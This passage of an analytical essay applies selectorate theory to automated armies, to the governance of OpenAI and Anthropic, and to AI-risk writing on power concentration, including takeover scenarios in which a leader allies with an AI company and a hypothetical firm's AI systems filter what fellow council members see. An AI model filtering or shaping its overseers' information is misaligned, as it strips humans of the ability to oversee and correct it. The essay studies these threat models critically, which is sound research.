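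The critique therefore shows that coalition size alone can't explain the democratic peace, but a different model may. Schwarz (2022), in *Explaining patterns in the onset of interstate war*, corrects the selectorate model in response to Arena and Nicoletti and to Debs and Goemans, then combines it with a standard model of bargaining. Competition at home can make a leader more or less willing to gamble, so war is possible even when both sides know everything about each other. The combined model predicts peace among democracies, which depends especially on economic development, and also peace among autocracies. Tangerås (2008), in *Democracy, autocracy and the likelihood of international conflict*, uses another model, in which voters can credibly punish a leader for a bad result but an autocrat's selectorate can't. In that model, two autocracies are the pair most likely to fight. The models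 give similar results for democracies but different ones for autocracies, where automation might change the most.

### If fewer soldiers die

No country has yet fought a war without risking its own people, so any claim about the effects of a fully automated army is an inference.

Democratic leaders care about casualties. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced within days that US forces would leave Somalia. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that it could keep bombing Libya without authorisation from Congress, partly because there were no American troops on the ground and little risk of American casualties.

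If voters forgave a defeat in which their country lost only machines, a leader with a large coalition might have a 60% chance of surviving it instead of 20%. She would then need a 75% chance of victory to go to war, down from 88%. She would still be choosier than most dictators, but she would find more wars acceptable.

Suppose automation halves a democracy's cost of war in the bargaining model. When the democracy makes an offer to a dictatorship, it demands 55 instead of 50, and the chance of war rises from zero to 25%. When a dictatorship makes the offer, the democracy looks harder to coerce, and the chance of war falls from 38% to 25%. If two democracies both automate, nothing changes, because the proposer becomes bolder but has less room to exploit the other side's fear of war.

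Voters may oppose war for reasons other than its costs. MIT OpenCourseWare quotes survey experiments by Jessica Weeks and Michael Tomz in which people in the United States and Britain were much less willing to support military strikes on a democracy than on an otherwise identical autocracy. The main reasons were that they found democracies less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack them, not that they expected higher costs or a greater risk of failure. This fits poorly with the selectorate explanation, though leaders may worry about costs that voters overlook. It also suggests that cheap weapons that spared a country's own soldiers would not remove all of the public's reluctance to attack another democracy.

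Casualties matter less to a ruler with a small coalition because her supporters can usually keep their own children away from the front. But deaths can still cause unrest, and she has to find new recruits, so machines would make a long war easier for her to sustain.

However, using drones doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Both armies in Ukraine rely on them and have still lost enormous numbers of people. Machines save lives mainly for a country whose soldiers and cities the enemy can't reach. Automation might therefore make a democracy more willing to attack a weak country but no more willing to attack a strong one.

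### If fighting hard becomes cheap

In the earlier example, only a ruler with more than 100,000 supporters would spend an extra $100 million on a war. If machines provided the same improvement for $5 million, the threshold would fall to 5,000 supporters. A ruler with 10,000 supporters would then fight as hard as a democratic leader, because each supporter would give up only $500 for something worth $1,000. A ruler with 100 supporters still wouldn't spend the money, because it would cost each of them $50,000.

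The ruler may not need to ask her supporters. In the worked example, she has $732 million a year left to spend as she likes, so she could buy the machines herself if she wanted to win badly enough. She could also send machines she already owns. The argument that small coalitions fight less hard is weakest for a ruler who has plenty of her own money and cares about conquest.

Large coalitions would therefore lose some of their military advantage. Democracies would less often have the overwhelming odds they need to attack a dictatorship, so they could start fewer of these wars. Dictators would have better odds against democracies and could start more wars. The prediction that democracies rarely fight each other would be less affected, because both sides would still fight hard and both leaders would still face voters if they lost.

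All this assumes the machines are cheap compared with what supporters would otherwise receive. An arms race could make them expensive again. If victory went to whichever side built more drones, a ruler would have to keep spending, and her supporters would again have to choose between the war and their own pay.

### If generals are no longer essential

Galtieri's fellow officers removed him after Argentina lost the Falklands War. If machines had made those officers dispensable, he might have stayed in power, and he would have had less to fear when he ordered the invasion.

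The table applies the survival formula to different kinds of army. A settlement still leaves each leader with a 90% chance of staying in office. The chances of staying in office after a defeat are illustrative.

| Leader's position | Chance of surviving defeat | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large coalition, soldiers die | 20% | 88% |
| Large coalition, only machines lost | 60% | 75% |
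| Small coalition, generals can remove her | 85% | 33% |
| Small coalition, generals dispensable | 89% | 9% |
| Small coalition, defeat destroys the machines that protect her | 20% | 88% |

Once generals can't punish her, a ruler might start a war that she has only a one in ten chance of winning. A small improvement in her safety makes her much more willing to fight, because losing would now leave her hardly worse off than a settlement would.

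A ruler with an automated army might also fight better. A general who expects prison or worse if he is dismissed may hide bad news, and that fear would not affect software that planned campaigns. But the ruler would no longer have officers who might warn her of a coming defeat.

The last row of the table suggests the opposite. A ruler who depends on human officers can lose an army abroad and still have loyal units at home. If the same machines fight her wars and keep her in power, losing them abroad could leave her defenceless against her own people. She would then have to be as careful about going to war as a democratic leader, or keep a separate force at home and fight with the rest. However few supporters she needed, she would still fear an enemy that could disable both forces or march on her capital.

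If the ruler were certain to stay in power whether she won, lost or negotiated, n and s would both be 100% and the formula would give zero divided by zero. Whether she went to war would then depend on what she wanted from it.

Making generals dispensable does not by itself shrink a democratic leader's coalition, because voters can still remove her after a defeat. They lose that power if an automated army also lets her ignore an election. Because her country would still hold elections, other democracies might keep treating it as one of their own while she judged the risks of war as a dictator would.

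## Does the theory apply to AI companies?

In the Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita said that selectorate theory covers all organisations, including companies. A democratic leader with an automated army still has to win elections, and a chief executive has to keep the support of a board of directors, which can dismiss her quickly. AI companies are an important case because they build the systems that could replace a ruler's supporters and are quickly automating their own work.

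### Shareholders, directors and pay

*Holding On To Power* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2024), an extract from *The Dictator's Handbook*, treats a listed company's shareholders, who often number in the millions, as its selectorate (S). The winning coalition (W) is the board and a few senior managers, usually no more than 10 to 15 people. Salaries, perks and share options are private goods, while dividends and a rising share price are public goods because every share gains equally. W/S is tiny in most listed companies, as it is in a dictatorship with rigged elections, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think a chief executive can usually buy loyalty cheaply.

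But a higher share price benefits only shareholders, and the largest ones most. A director who owns a lot of shares may therefore care more about the price than about her pay, even if the board is small.

The extract's main example is the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP). Carly Fiorina became chief executive in 1999 with a board of 14 people she had not chosen, three of them relatives of the founders. She cut the board to 11 within a year and to 10 by 2001. She then proposed a merger with a rival, Compaq. Two of the founders' sons, Walter Hewlett and David Woodley Packard, fought it and lost. After the merger, the board had 11 members, five of them from Compaq. In 2004, directors' pay doubled to more than $200,000 a year, while the dividend stayed at 32 cents a share.

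Fiorina had done roughly what the theory advises. She had reduced the number of her old supporters, added newcomers who owed her their seats, and raised pay for all of them. She still had to resign in February 2005. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith blame the share price, which fell from $53.43 the day before her appointment to about $20 when she left. A director who held just 3,000 shares throughout would have lost about $100,000, as much as the pay rise added in a year.

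This explanation is plausible, but it changes how we count the coalition. By headcount, W shrank and Fiorina should have become safer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reply that the board was large if we count the shares its members could vote. An analyst who can choose between the two counts once the outcome is known can explain either result. Also, both founders' sons had left the board well before it turned on her.

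Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also cite research finding that chief executives tend to last longer if they have close personal ties to directors, and that boards with more outsiders produce better returns for shareholders but put the chief executive's job at greater risk. This fits the theory's idea that leaders prefer supporters who like them, but it doesn't test whether the number of essential supporters matters.

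### Exit and the law

Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares in seconds, whereas few people can leave a dictatorship so easily. Selling removes a critic from the selectorate, which helps the chief executive. But if enough people sell, the share price falls and somebody may buy the company and replace her. Staff can leave too, and sometimes they become competitors, as Dario Amodei and several colleagues did when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

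Courts also enforce the promises companies make. A minister can't trust a dictator to keep paying his pension once a machine does his job, but a manager can sign a severance agreement and sue if the company breaks it. A chief executive should therefore find it much easier than a dictator to buy off the insiders she wants to replace with machines. The law also makes purges harder to hide. US disclosure rules kept Fiorina from surprising her directors the way Saddam Hussein surprised his officials.

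The analogy is weakest below the top of a company. As the blogger Goedecke points out, vice-presidents in a large technology company get their power from the people above them, who can fire anyone who disobeys. Vice-presidents rely on a few trusted subordinates for accurate information and to get projects done, but those subordinates can't choose a new vice-president.

### OpenAI in November 2023

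On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, so neither staff nor investors had a vote. It had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Removing Altman took four votes, so he needed the support of only one of the other four directors, but all four voted against him.

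Three days later, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The staff had no formal place in Altman's coalition, just as a power-station engineer has none in a dictator's. But they made their work conditional on who led the company, which in selectorate theory is much closer to a vote than to an ordinary strike over pay.

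It is harder to say how many of them were essential. The board might have given in to the 100 most senior researchers alone. Microsoft probably mattered as much as any of them. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and its promise of jobs for everyone made the threat believable. The promise also made signing the letter much safer than joining a coup, where officers may be shot if they fail, because employees would at worst have had to move to Microsoft.

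Many employees also had money at stake. A planned deal would have let them sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt. Since loyalty and money both gave employees a reason to support Altman, we can't tell which mattered more.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change on conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the company's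 structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

The directors therefore still have the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and the staff still have no vote on it. The outcome of a similar dispute today would again depend on whether the company could manage without the people who threatened to leave.

### Who could remove Anthropic's chief executive?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 but gave the buyers very little power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, describes five classes of shares.

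| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

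*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects four, one of whom needs further approval. If the founders agree, their single Class F share is therefore enough to elect the three directors chosen by the general vote, however public shareholders vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split the same way as the public's. The share expires once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days.

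This arrangement separates control from wealth. Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares and can do so without losing any say over the controlling vote. At HP, the founders' families cared about the share price because much of their money was in the company. Anthropic's founders could in time have much less money in theirs while keeping the same power.

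Suppose the three directors elected by the general vote support Amodei, and a simple majority of the board can dismiss him. All four directors chosen by the trust would have to vote against him to remove him, so he needs to keep the support of only one of them, which was also Altman's position in 2023.

The trustees could replace directors who refused to act. The trust has five places, one of them vacant when the company went public, and trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. If they choose directors the same way, three trustees who agree could replace most of the board. This would be a tiny coalition, but an unusual one, because the trustees should have no financial interest in the company. Higher pay or a higher share price would give them little reason to back a chief executive. If they cared only about Anthropic's public purpose, he would have to earn their support through what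 the company does.

The trustees can judge that only if they know what is happening inside the company. Lichtenberg lists them as the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Like the allies in Boix and Svolik's model, the trustees may need an insider to tell them when the company's leader has broken a promise.

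Others can also override the trustees. A few months before the IPO, Fortune described a law paper noting that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Mowshowitz says that under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Employees therefore have a small formal role at Anthropic that OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023, but they can't use it to elect a chief executive.

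### Would a walkout still work?

Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. Mowshowitz reads the filing's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

The strength of a staff threat to walk out depends on how much work would stop and for how long. Suppose a board would accept losing six months of progress to remove a chief executive. If a walkout stops 90% of the work and it takes a year to replace the staff, the company loses nearly 11 months of progress and the board gives in. If AI keeps half the work going and new people can take over in three months, the company loses six weeks and the board can refuse.

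The 90% figure overstates how far Anthropic has moved towards the second case. Suppose writing code used to take half of the staff's time. If Claude does 90% of that, people still do 55% of the original work, including deciding which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. If the AI can't make useful progress without those decisions, a walkout could still stop almost all the work.

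But fewer people might be enough to make those decisions. If 50 researchers directed all of a company's AI systems, they could organise a walkout more easily than 700 employees could. They would also be cheaper to buy off, since a bonus of $1 million each would cost $50 million instead of $700 million. The other employees would lose most of their leverage well before AI had taken over the research.

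Replacing staff with AI might not help the chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the staff used their leverage to protect him. If AI could have done their work, the board might have been able to keep him out. Automation strengthens whoever has legal control of the company and can direct its AI systems. That could be the chief executive, the board or a trust, and courts can settle which, whereas a dictator and a rival general who both claim to command the same drones have no court to settle their dispute.

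Staff have also restrained their employers. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, a US military AI project, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, though Maven continued with other contractors. A company whose AI systems did most of the work could ignore such a protest unless the systems refused as well.

Anthropic's Class E shares could preserve some of the employees' influence, because a vote counts the same whether or not anyone needs the voter's work. An employee with a Class E share resembles the pensioner in a closely fought British district, but pensioners keep their votes when they stop working. Unless former employees keep their Class E shares, replacing most of the staff would also shrink this small electorate.

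### Suppliers, investors and governments

Replacing staff with AI makes a company more dependent on the suppliers of its computing power. According to Zinner, Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that future leases alone came to $417 billion in the October filing. A chief executive who no longer feared a walkout by researchers would have more reason to fear losing access to chips.

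Many of these suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, had bought another $26.0 billion of Class N shares when the flotation closed. None of these shares gives them a general vote. Their leverage comes from contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

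A supplier that wanted only to be paid would be outside the coalition of Anthropic's chief executive, even if it could shut down the company's computers. It would be acting like a member if it made its help conditional on who ran the company, as OpenAI's staff did. Anthropic has several suppliers, which makes such a threat less serious, but some are so large that the others might struggle to replace them.

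Anthropic's cash gives it some protection from investors, much as oil revenue protects a ruler from taxpayers. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the flotation, and Zinner reports Anthropic's own estimate that the share sales will add about $117 billion. Together, these sums would cover the roughly $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026 more than three times over, without Anthropic asking investors for more. But its present cash is far less than its full $900 billion in commitments, so investors would regain some leverage if its revenue fell short.

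Governments have power over a company that no shareholder has. The export-control order of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone, whatever its directors or founders wanted. Courts can limit that power. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic through a supply-chain designation. A chief executive can therefore defy a government and keep her company, as long as the government obeys its courts. If she sold a president the means to ignore the courts, she too would lose their protection.

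## How has writing on AI risk used the theory, and where does it go wrong?

Writers on AI risk often warn that a president and an AI company could seize power together, or that governments will neglect people whose work they no longer need. Like selectorate theory, these arguments start from the people a ruler depends on. But few of these writers cite the theory, and several don't clearly distinguish between needing people's work and needing their support.

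### The popular version

*The Dictator's Handbook* reduces selectorate theory to five rules for rulers: keep the coalition small, keep a large pool of possible replacements, control the money, pay supporters just enough to keep them loyal, and never take money from supporters to help the public.

In 2016 CGP Grey, who makes educational videos, turned the book into a YouTube video called *The Rules for Rulers*, which doesn't mention selectorate theory by name. Grey begins by saying that no man rules alone, because a king needs somebody to run his army, collect his taxes and enforce his laws. Grey calls these people the "keys to power". The term describes functional dependence well, but it is a poor definition of a winning coalition (W) because it would include the tax clerk from the first section, who can't put a rival in power. Grey also argues that rulers treat people better where a country's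 wealth comes from the population's work than where it comes out of the ground. Drago and Laine now make a similar argument about AI.

LessWrong, a forum that publishes much of the writing on AI risk, also has a long overview of the theory. The overview follows the 2003 book and distinguishes W from the selectorate (S), but leaves out the equations and nearly all the statistical evidence. Its readers could easily miss that 33 of the 70 results Clarke and Stone rechecked lost significance or reversed. It also puts the Soviet Union among countries with hardly any public goods, although Soviet citizens had free health care and higher education.

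### Who cites the theory and who only resembles it

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws directly on the theory and cites *The Logic of Political Survival* in a footnote. It describes the coalition as the people a dictator needs "to administer the state and prevent popular uprisings", but most of the people who administer a state can't overthrow the dictator. The passage also treats automated armies and automated bureaucracies as one danger, although only automated armies are likely to shrink the winning coalition (W) much.

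*Gradual Disempowerment* resembles the theory but does not cite Bueno de Mesquita. It cites the historian Charles Tilly and the political scientist Margaret Levi on why states depend on their citizens. It argues that people keep economies, cultures and states roughly aligned with their interests both explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need their work to function. According to the paper, this alignment "has been stable only because of the necessity of human participation".

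For states, the paper looks at taxes, the security forces and the law. Officials and judges now have some discretion in interpreting laws, but if AI systems drafted and applied them, the law could become too complicated for people to use or criticise without AI. This could happen without anyone planning it, since a government may automate because it fears falling behind other countries or because software is cheaper than staff.

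In an 80,000 Hours profile published in April 2025 and updated that December, Rose Hadshar makes a similar argument about dependence without using the theory's terms. She points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. With enough AI workers, a small group could carry out projects of that size without convincing so many people that the work was acceptable.

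The Manhattan Project is an awkward example, because most of its workers didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Its leaders needed their work but didn't have to persuade them to support the project's purpose. A president who ordered soldiers to clear a parliament would find it harder to hide the purpose from them.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on a different theory, the "narrow corridor" of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which freedom lasts only while state and society keep each other in balance. This theory covers the danger of a state too weak to serve its voters, which a count of the ruler's supporters would miss.

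### A 23% chance that fewer than 25 people control the future

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in November 2026, nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would get about 12% from the paths the paper considers.

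The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make the forecast more consistent, but it adds no independent evidence. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result a lot. If a takeover needed five steps and each had a 75% chance of happening, the chance of a takeover would be 24%. At 65% for each step it would be 12%, and at 85% it would be 44%. This example is an illustration, not nonplus's own model, but it helps explain why the post gives wide ranges.

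Heads of government account for most of the 23%. In the largest routes, either a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that depend on a company's leader come to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to overcome its own government, which could see the threat and has the means to stop it.

Selectorate theory is more useful for judging the second of the two largest routes, in which a democratic leader seizes power with a company's help. She would have to escape her voters, so the number of people who could stop her matters a great deal. In the first route, an autocrat who overtook the democracies might already have a small coalition and not need to shrink it. That route depends more on which country leads in AI.

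The 23% is also not the chance that a winning coalition falls below 25 people, because the group that controls the future can be smaller than the coalition that keeps it in power. For example, if one president made every important decision but could lose office if any of 100 engineers sided with a rival, one person would control the future while W was 100.

### Voters who are no longer useful

The most common mistake is to assume that everyone's power comes from being useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly avoids this, because it separates voting from work and notes that security forces can refuse orders or let a government fall. But it also argues that a state would need to satisfy voters less once they paid less tax. In the earlier revenue model, this effect was small as long as the leader still needed half the selectorate.

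The paper's conclusion could still be right if somebody took away the votes or ignored them. The paper partly explains how that could happen. It argues that governments would lose less by rolling back civil liberties, and that automated security forces could put down the resulting protests.

frmsaul (2026), in *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, makes the opposite assumption. The post argues that voters in rich democracies put up with inequality because they think policies that favour the rich, such as low taxes on capital gains, bring economic growth. Once superintelligent AI does all the work and decides where to invest, those policies would no longer buy growth, and frmsaul expects people to vote against inequality at once.

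This separates coalition membership from usefulness, since people who do no work can still vote out a government. But it assumes that officials and soldiers would enforce the result of the vote. The rich would have a strong motive to stop that vote from counting. Frmsaul's "pick two" of inequality, democracy and superintelligence also allows for a future without democracy.

### Rulers who can't choose their coalition

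Bueno de Mesquita and Smith don't believe that a ruler can change W at will, and their formal models include coups and revolutions that punish rulers who try. But the first rule in *The Dictator's Handbook* is to keep the coalition small, and a reader who knows only the rules could conclude that a dictator will replace her generals as soon as the machines are good enough.

80,000 Hours is more careful in its profile. It expects powerful people to "fight tooth and nail" to keep their power, and points out that having very good AI doesn't by itself put anyone in charge of a government. It sees the self-interest of today's elites as a reason for optimism, because most of them would lose out if a rival took everything. The low estimate that nonplus gives for company leaders rests on similar reasoning.

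But the profile's optimistic case depends on elites recognising the threat in time and acting together, which could be difficult for officers threatened by automation. 80,000 Hours also warns that fast progress or deliberate concealment could keep people from understanding what is happening.

The profile describes how a company or country might avoid much of this resistance by outgrowing everyone else without seizing any institution. No company now earns as much as 1% of world income. If one started at 1% and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 24 years. Its leaders would still need their board and suppliers, and governments would have two decades to tax the company, break it up or take it over. 80,000 Hours acknowledges many complications.

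### Is a smaller coalition safer?

*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI could gradually remove the need for humans and produce states "more stable and totalitarian than any previous ones have been". That could happen, but a smaller coalition doesn't guarantee stability. In the basic model, a leader with a small coalition keeps more money, but leaders with large coalitions also survive every challenge, so the model can't show that a smaller coalition makes a leader safer.

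Suppose a ruler replaces 1,000 officers with ten machine operators. A successful coup would have needed hundreds of the officers, but any one of the operators could hand her machines to a rival. If each operator has an independent 1% chance of doing so each year, she has a 37% chance of lasting ten years. With five operators, she would have a 61% chance. Her safety depends on how many supporters she needs, how many of them would have to defect to remove her, and how likely they are to defect.

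Gunitsky and Schneier avoid the mistake by arguing that an automated state would depend on its engineers, the "digital praetorians." The LessWrong post's argument would be stronger if it were about a ruler whose machines nobody could take over.

### Evidence from countries that still needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, to illustrate how AI could weaken democracy. It also mentions South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education. These cases fit the idea that rulers treat people better when they need them.

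However, most of the evidence on oil comes from countries that were already dictatorships or had weak institutions, and even the richest oil states still needed soldiers, officials and migrant workers. Applying it to an established democracy in which machines do nearly everything is a large extrapolation. The paper partly concedes this when it says that the importance of people's participation is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen its absence. For the same reason, no existing dataset can show how large the effect would be.

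*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* makes a weaker claim, offered only as a hypothesis, that industrialisation gave ordinary people unusual leverage by bringing workers together in cities where they could strike and by making states depend on their taxes and their willingness to fight. It also acknowledges that scholars don't agree on which of these developments caused democracy. If several did, losing one might not end democracy.

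### What these writers add

In selectorate theory, a coalition usually changes size because somebody acts, as when a ruler purges her allies, officers stage a coup, or a crowd forces a new constitution. Writers on AI risk have recognized that supporters can also lose their usefulness while the rules stay the same, for example when generals keep their posts alongside an automated force.

The loss could begin before the machines are ready. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and companies stop developing skills that they expect AI to take over. If young officers stopped learning to command troops because they expected drones to replace them, a ruler might face fewer capable rivals before buying any drones.

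The 80,000 Hours profile illustrates a similar shift with an invented company, Apex AI, which holds three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI development. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, Apex's systems draft most of the proposals, assess the options and filter what the other members see. Apex still holds only three seats, and the other six members could outvote it, but they no longer have an independent way to learn of reasons to do so.

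In selectorate theory, supporters know roughly what each candidate offers and want the same things whoever is in power. Hadshar questions both assumptions in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The interview describes a future United States where the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits still wins. In this scenario, people are happy because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

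The election rules in this scenario still require a large coalition, and voters get much of what the theory predicts. But a rival could normally win votes by also offering voters a say in the remaining decisions, so the scenario works only if voters don't care about those decisions or don't know who makes them, or if no candidate is willing to raise the subject. AI that shaped people's opinions could make all three conditions more likely.

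*Gradual Disempowerment* also points out that replacing lost wages with government payments would leave people open to pressure from the government, whereas taxpayers have some leverage over a government that depends on their work. In the theory's terms, an income that everyone receives whatever their politics is a public good. If officials could stop paying anyone who joined the opposition, it would become a private good, and people without wages would depend on it.

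The paper's most radical suggestion is that politicians might lose control as well. They could come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until neither they nor their voters were really making the decisions. Selectorate theory is about whom a leader must please to stay in office, so we can't use it to predict what a government would do if its leader no longer decided policy.
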